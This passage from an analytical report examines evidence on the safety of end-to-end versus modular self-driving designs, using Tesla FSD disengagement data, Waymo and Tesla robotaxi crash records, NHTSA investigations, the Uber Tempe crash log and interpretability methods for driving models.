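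Generated scenes also become less stable as they get longer. Waymo says some situations, such as negotiating a narrow lane, take longer to play out, and it built a more efficient version of its model for them. Simulations from comma.ai last at most seven seconds and nuPlan's last 15, which is too short for a standoff beside a truck.

Engineers need road data to estimate a crash rate from a failure rate in simulation. If a car fails in 2% of simulated encounters with vehicles that cut in, its risk on the road depends on how often vehicles cut in per million miles and on whether real drivers cut in more or less sharply than simulated ones.

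## What drivers' intervention logs say about Tesla's switch

Tesla replaced a hand-written planner with a single network in cars its customers were already driving, so its records could show how the change affected driving on real roads, but Tesla does not publish them. In August 2024 it claimed 1.6 billion miles of driving with Full Self-Driving (FSD), while the best public data set covered 150,000 miles, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving data makes Elon Musk lower expectations* (2024). Volunteers logged all the miles in that data set, which equal about one in every 10,000 that Tesla claimed.

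### The community tracker

Elias Martinez, a former US Marine and an early tester of Tesla's software, runs the FSD Community Tracker, a volunteer website. According to *‘Elon is gambling’* (Hetzner, 2025), drivers log problems on the car's screen during a trip and upload them later. Weekly recognition for the top contributors makes logging a friendly competition.

The FSD Community Tracker defines a disengagement as the driver having to steer, brake or accelerate because the car is driving wrongly. A light tap on the accelerator does not count. A disengagement is critical if safety was at stake, for example because the car was about to cause an accident, run a red light or drive on the wrong side of the road. Disengagements for wrong lanes, awkward merges or discourtesy to other drivers are non-critical.

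If a Tesla pulls out round the double-parked truck while a car is approaching, and the Tesla's driver brakes, the tracker counts a critical disengagement. If the Tesla waits too long and the driver taps the accelerator, the tracker counts no disengagement. Even in the first case, a calmer driver might have waited to see whether the Tesla would brake by itself, and logged nothing.

In mid-2026, Roth extracted the data behind the tracker's charts for *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* and found records from 387 testers across all versions. The table combines Roth's figures with earlier readings from Hetzner and Electrek (2024, 2025) and a later one from The Standard's *Tesla shares surge as Musk promises wide FSD v15 rollout next month*.

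| Version | Miles per critical disengagement | Date of reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4.4 | 208 | Mid-2026 | Roth |
| 12.3.6 | 181 | August 2024 | Electrek |
| 12.6.4 | 209 | Mid-2026 | Roth |
| 13, all releases | 489 | February 2025 | Electrek |
| 13.2.9 | 340 | July 2025 | Hetzner |
| 13.2.9 | 395 | Mid-2026 | Roth |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 | Mid-2026 | Roth |
| 14, all releases | 1,950 | June 2026 | Roth |
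| 14 | 1,000 to 1,400 | November 2026 | The Standard |

The figure for version 12.3.6 covers 24,000 miles, and the figure for version 13 covers nearly 16,000. Electrek later counted 40,000 miles on version 13.2.9. Version 15 has no row because coverage of its launch in late November 2026 still relied on figures for version 14.

### How far chance can move the figures

Suppose testers drive 4,000 miles on a new version and log ten critical disengagements, or one every 400 miles. If such events are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution:

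chance of k events = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Here m is the average number of events expected in 4,000 miles, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. If m were 4.8, the chance of seeing ten or more events would be 2.5%. If m were 18.4, the chance of seeing ten or fewer would also be 2.5%. The values in between form a 95% interval for m. Dividing 4,000 miles by 18.4 and by 4.8 converts this to a range of roughly 220 to 830 miles per event. A rival version measured at 250 or 800 miles per event might therefore be just as good.

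Early figures for new versions have misled people in this way. In August 2024, some Tesla fans celebrated a figure of 331 miles between events for version 12.5. That figure was based on only 1,591 miles of driving and about five events, so its confidence interval runs from roughly 140 to 980 miles. Once testers had driven more than 14,000 miles on version 12.5.1, the figure was 174 miles.

Version 14.1, which went only to early-access users, produced a much larger spike, to 9,263 miles per critical disengagement. The figure for version 14.2 was 1,642. Roth attributes the spike to a small number of unusually clean drives, which is probably right. If the 9,263 figure came from two critical disengagements, for example, its interval would run from about 2,600 to 76,000 miles. But Roth's code gives an interval of 9,138 to 9,388, which is far too narrow. That precision would require about 20,000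 critical disengagements over nearly 200 million miles of driving.

### From version 11 to version 12

The comparison between versions 11 and 12 matters most for the architecture, and the tracker's main measure hardly changed between them. Version 12.3.6 had a figure of 181 miles, but the interval runs from about 150 to 215, so the result is compatible with the 208 miles for version 11.4.4. Version 12.6.4 had almost exactly the same figure as 11.4.4.

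In Roth's data, the share of drives without a critical disengagement was 95.2% in March 2023, 82.2% in November 2023 and 95.7% in March 2024. The size of the improvement therefore depends on the starting month. By March 2024, the share had risen 13.5 percentage points since November 2023 but only 0.5 points since March 2023.

Comparing versions also doesn't fully separate the old code from the new network, because Tesla moved city driving to the network first. Highway driving followed at the end of September 2024, according to *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing* (Hetzner, 2025). The August 2024 figure for 12.3.6 therefore mixes city miles driven by the network with highway miles driven by the old code.

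These figures are evidence against the idea that the single network made supervised driving much safer as soon as it arrived, but they don't show that the change was a mistake. Nebot and Berrio Perez credit version 12 with smoother and less hesitant driving, which a count of critical disengagements would largely miss. Matching a planner that engineers had tuned for years would also be a respectable result for the first release of a new design, particularly if the design then improved faster.

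Version 14 did improve on version 13. Before its release, Electrek, a frequent critic of Tesla's claims, expected it to reach 800 to 1,200 miles, and most later readings were within or above that range. Roth puts the gain over version 13 at five to eight times, but the figures in the same analysis, 1,500 to 2,000 miles for version 14 and 395 miles for 13.2.9, give a gain of about four to five times.

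All of this later improvement happened after Tesla had adopted the end-to-end design. Tesla can argue that the new architecture made the improvement possible. Waymo could reply that components trained together would have gained as much from the same data and computers. We can't tell from the tracker's data which is right.

### What else changed

Tesla changed the hardware along with the software. Version 13 was available only on cars with Tesla's newer computer, HW4. At Tesla's shareholder meeting in December 2026, Elon Musk said that the older HW3 computer has about one-eighth of HW4's effective memory bandwidth (Teslarati, *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for*, 2026). By version 14, Tesla had also made the network far larger than in version 12 and added training data from more places and kinds of weather.

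The mix of roads matters as well. In February 2025 testers of version 13 logged 624 highway miles per critical disengagement, while Roth's city figure for version 13.2 is 217. The combined figure depends on how much of the driving is on highways:

combined figure = 1 ÷ (highway share ÷ 624 + city share ÷ 217)

The result rises from 322 miles with half the driving on highways to 454 with 80% on highways. The same software appears 41% better because people drove it on easier roads. The city figure is also uncertain, since Hetzner gives only 40 miles for the same version, though that number may include non-critical disengagements.

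Location has a larger effect. Roth's figures are 2,524 miles in Texas, 345 in California and 80 in Oregon, so the national average could change considerably if a few busy testers moved or lost interest.

Following the same people from one version to the next removes some of these differences. Roth compared 17 testers who used both versions 13 and 14. On average, their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 1.6 percentage points, and 12 of the 17 improved or held steady. For 23 testers of versions 12 and 13, the average gain was 3.7 points, but the median was zero. These samples are small, and they exclude anyone who had no critical disengagement on one of the versions. Because 76% of the tester records for version 14 had no critical disengagement, Roth left out many of the people for whom it worked best. Roth does not report the same comparison for versions 11 and 12, where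 it would be most useful.

Drivers' behavior also changes as the software improves. A writer for Electrek who often travels hundreds of miles on version 14 without intervening admits to becoming complacent. If drivers wait longer before they brake, critical disengagements become rarer even if the car makes just as many mistakes. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter* describes a May 2026 update that displays the miles since the driver's last intervention. The counter may have strengthened this effect by giving drivers with a long streak a small reason not to brake.

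A doubling in the tracker's figure might therefore come mostly from better software, or mostly from more highway miles and more patient drivers. A rise from about 200 miles to well over 1,000 is harder to attribute to miles and drivers alone, and probably reflects better driving by the software.

### An outside test and Tesla's own numbers

Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving third-party testing shows ridiculous 13 miles between interventions* reports that AMCI, an independent testing company, road-tested Tesla's software and had to intervene once every 13 miles on average. The tracker's figures for version 12.5.1 at the time were 174 miles per critical disengagement and 31 miles per disengagement of any kind. AMCI counted all interventions, so its figure is more comparable to the 31 miles. Professional testers may choose harder roads or intervene sooner than owners do, but the gap still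 suggests that the volunteers' logs make the software look better than an outsider would find it.

Tesla publishes several kinds of results, but not the number of miles between takeovers. Its *Article 39* dashboard, for example, reports over 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities, with no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99%. Testing the same junctions repeatedly helps catch regressions but is a poor way to find unexpected problems.

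Tesla's boldest claim is the 25-fold improvement in version 15, which it has described in three ways. The release notes refer to the "critical intervention rate", which counts takeovers. In its announcement, Tesla promises 25 times better handling of "safety critical cases", which could be a score on a set of selected scenes. Phil Duan, who helps lead Tesla's self-driving work, wrote that version 15 is 25 times "safer" than version 14 across the fleet, which sounds like a claim about crashes. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out that Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or said what it measured the improvement against.

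Tesla also changed how drivers label their takeovers. Version 14 had a menu that stayed on the screen until the driver chose a reason, and many owners pressed "Critical" just to get rid of it, according to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026). Version 15 has no such menu. Tesla has not said whether it used those labels in its baseline. If it did, part of the improvement could come from removing the menu.

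Tesla has a mixed record of achieving the improvements it promises. It said version 13 would go five to six times as far between necessary interventions as version 12.5. By February 2025, the tracker showed an improvement of about 2.7 times, from 183 miles to 489.

*Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports Electrek's estimate that a 25-fold gain would mean about 50,000 miles between critical interventions. The tracker could hardly confirm that. If testers see no events, a common rule of thumb puts the lower limit of the 95% range for miles between events at the distance driven divided by three. To show 50,000 miles, they would need to drive 150,000 miles without a critical disengagement, which is as far as they had driven on all versions together by August 2024. Duan himself says that the difference only shows up over millions of miles.

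Even if the claim is correct, it is weak evidence about how modular and end-to-end designs compare. Versions 14 and 15 are both end-to-end, and a company with a modular system could also train its perception network on internet videos, as Tesla did for version 15.

### Takeovers are not crashes

In July 2025 Joe Tegtmeyer, a passenger in one of Tesla's Austin robotaxis, reported that the car had failed to detect an approaching train at a level crossing. The safety observer stopped it. The tracker would count this as one critical disengagement, the same as a car starting to roll through a red light at an empty junction, even though the train could have killed somebody and the red light would probably have led to a fine at worst.

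Converting takeovers into crashes therefore requires a number that the logs do not contain:

miles per crash without a driver = miles per critical disengagement ÷ share of those takeovers that prevented a crash

If one takeover in ten prevented a crash, a rate of one critical disengagement every 1,950 miles would mean a crash every 19,500 miles without a driver. If one in 1,000 did, the car would crash every 1.95 million miles. By Tesla's figures, the average American driver has a major collision about every 660,000 miles, so the software could be far worse than a person or considerably better. This calculation also leaves out crashes the supervisor failed to prevent.

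Roth tries to relate critical disengagements to crashes by dividing Tesla's 5.3 million supervised miles per major crash by 1,950 miles per critical disengagement, which gives about 2,700 disengagements per crash. But those crashes happened with a human supervising, so the ratio mainly shows that people who take over usually do so in time. In a car with nobody to take over, an unknown share of the other cases would also end in a crash.

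Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy has set a stricter standard. According to Electrek, he said unsupervised driving requires as many miles per critical intervention as humans drive between collisions, about 700,000 by Tesla's figures at the time. This standard is cautious because it treats every critical intervention as a prevented crash. At 50,000 miles per critical intervention, version 15 would need a 14-fold improvement to meet it.

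Comparisons with Waymo's takeovers are no more reliable. Hetzner cites 17,311 miles per intervention for Waymo, from 2023 data, while Electrek gave 95,000 the following year. The California DMV, which collects intervention reports from companies that test in the state, warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. It also excludes systems below Level 3, so the reports don't cover Tesla's supervised driving.

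### The data that would isolate the architecture

Tesla could have tested the effect of the switch by randomly assigning HW4 cars either the hand-written planner or the network, without telling drivers which they had. Reviewers who also did not know which system a car was running could then have judged from video whether each takeover was necessary, separately for highways and cities.

This would not take much driving. If the old planner needed a critical takeover every 200 miles and the network needed one every 400, about 10,000 miles with each would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five, and Tesla's customers together drive that far in a very short time.

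Tesla's closest known approach to such an experiment is the highway switch of September 2024, which came partway through version 12.5. Comparing takeovers on the same cars and roads in the weeks before and after the switch would be much more informative than comparing versions 11 and 14. The public figures are too confusing to use. Musk praised a rise in highway miles per critical intervention from 85 in version 12.5 to 724 in version 13.2, but the 85 figure includes releases from before the switch. It is also lower than the 183 miles for all driving on version 12.5, even though highways are normally easier than cities.

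Even a perfect experiment of this kind would compare the network only with Tesla's own hand-written planner. Testing the single network against Waymo's design would require building a matched pair of systems, as for a fair simulator test, and giving both to the same drivers. Tesla has the cars and recordings to do this, but no obvious commercial reason to build a version with connected components.

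## What crash records say about design

Drivers' logs record each time a person stepped in. Crashes are the more direct measure when nobody is at the wheel, and companies must report them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. But companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

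### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

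| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human drivers, expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

Three crashes is a small count, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 crashes would be 85% fewer than 58.

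The choice of benchmark could matter more. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For the injury figure, it adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which raises the human rate to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without that correction, the human rate would be 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower instead of 82%.

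Crash rates for human drivers include people who are drunk or tired, and many who drive older cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. There is no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

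Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 expected. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and a car can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind.

Waymo's own researchers wrote the peer-reviewed papers behind this method. An early one, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million miles. The current rate of 0.67 is higher but falls within the earlier rate's 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.2, which is wide because that rate came from only about three crashes.

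The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. It uses crash reports from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. These city figures include crashes that only damaged property, so they don't contradict Waymo's claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

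### How many miles a claim needs

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a claim about them needs far more driving. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, worked out how much. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had the same rate, its chance of driving a given distance without a death would be:

chance of no deaths = e^(−1.09 × miles ÷ 100 million)

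Cars with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A company whose cars have driven that far without one can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, a death rate below the human one.

At the end of June, Waymo was less than 4 million miles short of the required 275 million. The Verge Today (2026) reports that it drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it probably passed that distance in early July. But Waymo does not publish fatal crashes separately, and some of its three crashes with serious injury or death may have been fatal. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. The national death rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on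 deaths.

Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a death rate 20% below the human one. A simple approximation gives about the same answer:

miles = new rate × (1.645 ÷ difference between the rates)²

The new rate is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and the difference from the old rate is 0.218, so the fleet would need to drive about 5 billion miles, which would take about 24 years at 4 million miles a week. The approximation assumes a bell curve, which is inaccurate when a fleet has had only a few fatal crashes.

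Comparing injury rates takes far fewer miles than comparing death rates. RAND puts the US rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet with no injuries would need only about 3.9 million miles to show that its rate was lower.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla announced in July that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without anyone supervising from inside the car (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By 18 October the total was 3.1 million miles, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), which summarises Tesla's safety report. Nearly nine-tenths of those miles were therefore driven in about three months.

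Tesla reports no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury collisions over the same distance, 4.1 with an airbag deployment and 0.52 with a pedestrian or cyclist. If those estimates are right, average human drivers would have had about a one in 9,000 chance of causing no injury collisions, a one in 60 chance of no airbag deployments and a 59% chance of not hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The absence of pedestrian and cyclist collisions is therefore very little evidence that Tesla's system is safer than human drivers.

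Tesla's injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. It leaves out crashes such as one Tesla describes, in which another vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone in the other vehicle went to hospital. Waymo would count such a crash. If this is the only injury crash Tesla excluded, Tesla's rate by Waymo's definition is one in 3.1 million miles, or 0.32 per million, about half of Waymo's 0.67. But with a single crash, the 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 1.8, so Tesla's injury-crash rate could be much lower than Waymo's or nearly three times as high.

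Even 1.8 is below the human rate of about 2.9 that Tesla's estimate implies. This is encouraging evidence for a single-network system on the streets where Tesla operates, although Tesla chose those streets and compiled the figures itself.

The federal crash reports are harder to turn into a rate. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) counts 43 reports from Tesla's robotaxi service, with a median speed of 1 mph before the crash. Dividing 43 by the 3.1 million miles driven without safety monitors on board would give the wrong rate, because the reports also include cars that had them.

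Fortune (2026) cites an earlier Electrek estimate that Tesla's cars crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says people crash. The estimate covered about 800,000 paid miles, mostly with monitors, and included a car that backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph. In IIHS's sample of other companies' crashes, only 22% were serious enough for a person to report. If the same share applied to Tesla, its rate would be about one such crash every 260,000 miles, close to the human rate in Electrek's comparison.

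In December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, points out that the total may include supervised driving. Tesla's driverless counter stood at 3.6 million on 25 October and had risen by about half a million in a week. To reach 10 million by 2 December, the cars would have had to drive about twice that far each week.

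Tesla has released descriptions of at least some robotaxi crashes. EVwire (2026) describes two in June in which other drivers hit a stationary Tesla. The Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, entered service in Austin on 3 September, the day NHTSA opened an audit of its certification. AutoGuide lists four low-speed crashes in the service. In one, a Cybercab carrying a passenger drove over a raised edge in a car park, crossed the pavement and dropped off the kerb.

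Four other Cybercab crashes involved cars that had steering wheels and test drivers. One happened at 53 mph, and another sent someone to hospital. Tesla redacted the descriptions of all four as confidential business information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also found redacted records for deaths involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Outsiders can tell from these records that the software was on, but not what it did.

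Crash records from other driverless fleets add little. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox, but neither company had provided its mileage. Wayve's London service with Uber would be the most useful comparison for a single network, but it launched only in September 2026.

### Reduced visibility and school zones

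NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's supervised system. In March 2026 it opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars and follows a 2024 preliminary evaluation. The alleged defect is in the software that should detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver in time. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the investigation covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the agency plans to examine six more incidents.

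In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. It says the evidence raises concerns, but it has not concluded that the cars have a defect. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for the background to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of cameras.

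The case is better evidence about sensors and warnings than about single networks. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before Tesla released version 12, so the car was probably using a hand-written planner. Low sun can blind the cameras of either design. NHTSA has asked which software version each car was running, and the answers could show whether the problem continued after the switch to version 12.

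Poor visibility matters even more for robotaxis because they have no driver to warn. Tesla's driverless cars had covered only 113,000 miles in rain by mid-October. At Tesla's average rate for human drivers, people would have about 0.3 injury crashes over that distance, so the absence of injuries in rain is weak evidence of safety.

The school-zone case is at a much earlier stage. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in these zones. NHTSA opened the petition for review on 9 October and is deciding whether to grant it. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA lists four reports and no crashes. If the allegation is true, a written speed limit could help only if the software recognised when a school zone was active.

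### What the records can say about architecture

Austin offers the closest comparison because Waymo and Tesla both operate there. Waymo has had 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin. At that rate, Tesla would have had about 1.1 injury crashes in the 2.1 million driverless miles it had driven there by mid-October. A fleet as safe as Waymo's would have a one in three chance of having no injury crashes over that distance. To show that its cars were safer than Waymo's, Tesla would need to drive about 5.8 million miles in Austin without an injury crash, as Waymo defines it.

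A comparison over more miles would still be between Waymo's and Tesla's whole systems, which differ in sensors and maps as well as software. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who note that Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, and Tesla's service is much younger.

Tesla and Waymo also use remote staff differently. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026) describes five crashes that happened after a remote operator took control of a Tesla robotaxi. In one, the software had got stuck and the safety operator in the car could not get it to move, so the remote operator took over and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla does not disclose how often its remote operators take over, so outsiders cannot tell how much they contribute to its low injury rate. Waymo told a US senator that its remote staff only advise the car, which can reject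 the advice. Waymo also has a tool for moving a blocked car at up to 2 mph, but said it had used this only in training.

Waymo's crash record is strong evidence that a system of jointly trained components can drive more safely than people on city streets when the car also has several types of sensor, detailed maps and a separate check on its plans. The record does not show that a single network would do worse with the same sensors, maps and check.

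Waymo's structure does not prevent every crash either. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car was travelling at about 17 mph and, according to Waymo, braked to about 6 mph before the impact, which would have removed about seven-eighths of its kinetic energy. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating. To learn whether the car could have stopped in time, investigators need to know when the software first detected the child and why the car was travelling at 17 mph outside a school.

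## Whether anyone can tell why a learned driver acted

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is investigating Waymo's Santa Monica crash, traced what the software did in an earlier crash. In March 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. Uber's software was a modular pipeline that logged what each stage passed to the next.

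### What the Tempe log revealed

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. NTSB reconstructed how it labelled her and where it predicted she would go:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or other, alternating | Next lane or stationary, alternating |
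| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's way |

Whenever perception changed an object's label, the prediction stage discarded the object's earlier positions, so it had no record of the woman's movement across the road. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only after labelling the person a pedestrian several times in a row, and it never labelled the woman a pedestrian.

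By 1.2 seconds before the impact, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the software's limits allowed. In such emergencies, the software delayed braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard, because Uber worried about false alarms. After that second, the software planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph.

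A car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop within its limits of 7 metres per second squared for braking and 5 metres per second cubed for jerk. Without braking, it would cover that distance in about 2.1 seconds. The car could therefore have stopped in time if the software had predicted the woman's path correctly 2.5 seconds before impact.

The fault lay partly in the interface between perception and prediction. Perception mislabelled the pedestrian, and when her label changed, the software deleted the positions it had already measured for her. Elluswamy complains about this kind of information loss, and components that exchange learned vectors might have kept the positions. But investigators could find the fault because the interface was readable, and Uber could fix it by changing the code to keep an object's earlier positions.

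Uber also removed the one-second delay and ran the recorded sensor data through its newer software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version included other changes too, so the replay doesn't show how much each fix contributed. The log records when the labels changed but not why.

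### Readable outputs, probes and attention maps

If a single network had been driving in Tempe and had listed a pedestrian crossing the road, engineers would know that it could detect her, but not why the car drove on. The network's plan can be inconsistent with the objects it lists, as is also possible with Tesla's auxiliary outputs and UniAD's object list.

A cost map is more closely tied to the decision. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) describes planners that predict a cost for each location over the next few seconds and use these costs to rank candidate paths. A low cost at the spot where the woman was walking would explain why the planner chose a path through it, but not why the network gave that spot a low cost.

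Engineers can also train a probe, a small separate model that reads one fact from a network's internal vectors, such as where a nearby car is heading. Jeon and colleagues used probing to study planners that recognised a dangerous vehicle's direction too late. But a probe can find information that the planner never uses, and a powerful probe may compute the answer itself. A better test is to alter that information inside the network and check whether the planned path changes.

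Attention maps highlight the parts of an image that a network responds to most strongly. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn added a training loss that makes these maps more precise by encouraging the network's features to respond to different parts of the image. They report that their more interpretable network committed fewer infractions in the CARLA simulator. The loss may have improved the driving directly, so this result doesn't show that interpretability made the network safer.

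They also scored the maps partly by how well the highlighted areas matched known objects. This score can be misleading, because a map could highlight the woman in Tempe even if the network had treated her as a parked vehicle.

### Replaying a scene with one element changed

Engineers can test what caused an action by running a recorded scene twice and changing one element the second time. If the car swerves around a double-parked truck but drives straight when the truck is erased from the images, the truck caused the swerve. This test works with any design because it needs only the system's inputs and outputs.

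But the edit has to be thorough. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used a tool that erases an object along with its shadows and reflections. They rejected scenes that still showed traces of the object, such as the red glow of a missing car's tail lights, because a network might brake for the glow.

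Even a perfect edit to the scene can mislead engineers when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the action. If a car stops for both a red light and a pedestrian, it will still stop when engineers remove only the pedestrian, so the pedestrian will seem irrelevant.

Some objects also matter only because of what they might do. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a car approaching a green light with a pedestrian beside the crosswalk and a parked vehicle on the right. Removing either one might not change how the car drives, but the pedestrian could step out within half a second. To find out whether the network would respond, engineers have to replay the scene with the pedestrian stepping out, so they must already have thought of that danger.

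### Alpamayo's written reasons

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are vision-language-action models that write a short reason, called a "Chain of Causation", before they output a trajectory. A typical reason is that the car should move right because a stopped truck blocks the left side of its lane.

*Alpamayo-R1* describes how NVIDIA creates the training examples. Annotators watch two seconds of a recording and note what might affect the driver. They then watch the next six seconds, choose the driver's decision from a fixed list and write a sentence that links it to what they noted. This order keeps them from citing events that had not yet happened. People label or check roughly a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 label the rest. No one can ask the driver, so each label is an informed guess about the driver's reasons.

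NVIDIA then uses reinforcement learning with three kinds of reward. For the first, another AI model compares the written reason with the reference and grades it from 0 to 5. The second is a consistency check, which converts the planned path into simple motions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and gives 1 if both speed and steering match the behaviour described in the text and 0 otherwise. The third scores the path itself, with penalties for collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human's path.

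NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model:

| Training | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Safety reward added | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

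When NVIDIA rewarded only the reasoning, the text scored higher but matched the car's motion less often, so a convincing reason is poor evidence of what the car will do. The consistency reward corrected the mismatch, but it checks only the stated action, not the stated cause. If the text says the car is slowing for a pedestrian when it is slowing because the vehicle ahead is braking, the reward is still 1.

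Training on written reasons also improved the driving somewhat. On difficult scenes, the path error was 0.868 metres, against 0.994 for a model trained only on trajectories. Across 75 simulated scenarios, the rate at which the car left the drivable area fell from 17% to 11%. The rate of close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, but this could easily be chance because the uncertainties were 2 to 3 percentage points.

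A model can benefit from such training without using its written reasons to decide, as EMMA's results suggested. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) therefore distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model decided.

### Whether the reasons cause the driving

Alpamayo's design allows it to generate a trajectory without relying on its written reason. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the part that generates the trajectory has access to the model's internal data about the images and the car's past motion, as well as the written reason. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes some other designs in which the text and the trajectory come from the same visual features, and the trajectory does not explicitly depend on the text.

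Manalu and colleagues tested the connection by leaving the scene unchanged and rewriting the model's reason. Because any rewording can shift the path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

effect of meaning = shift after a change of meaning − shift after a paraphrase

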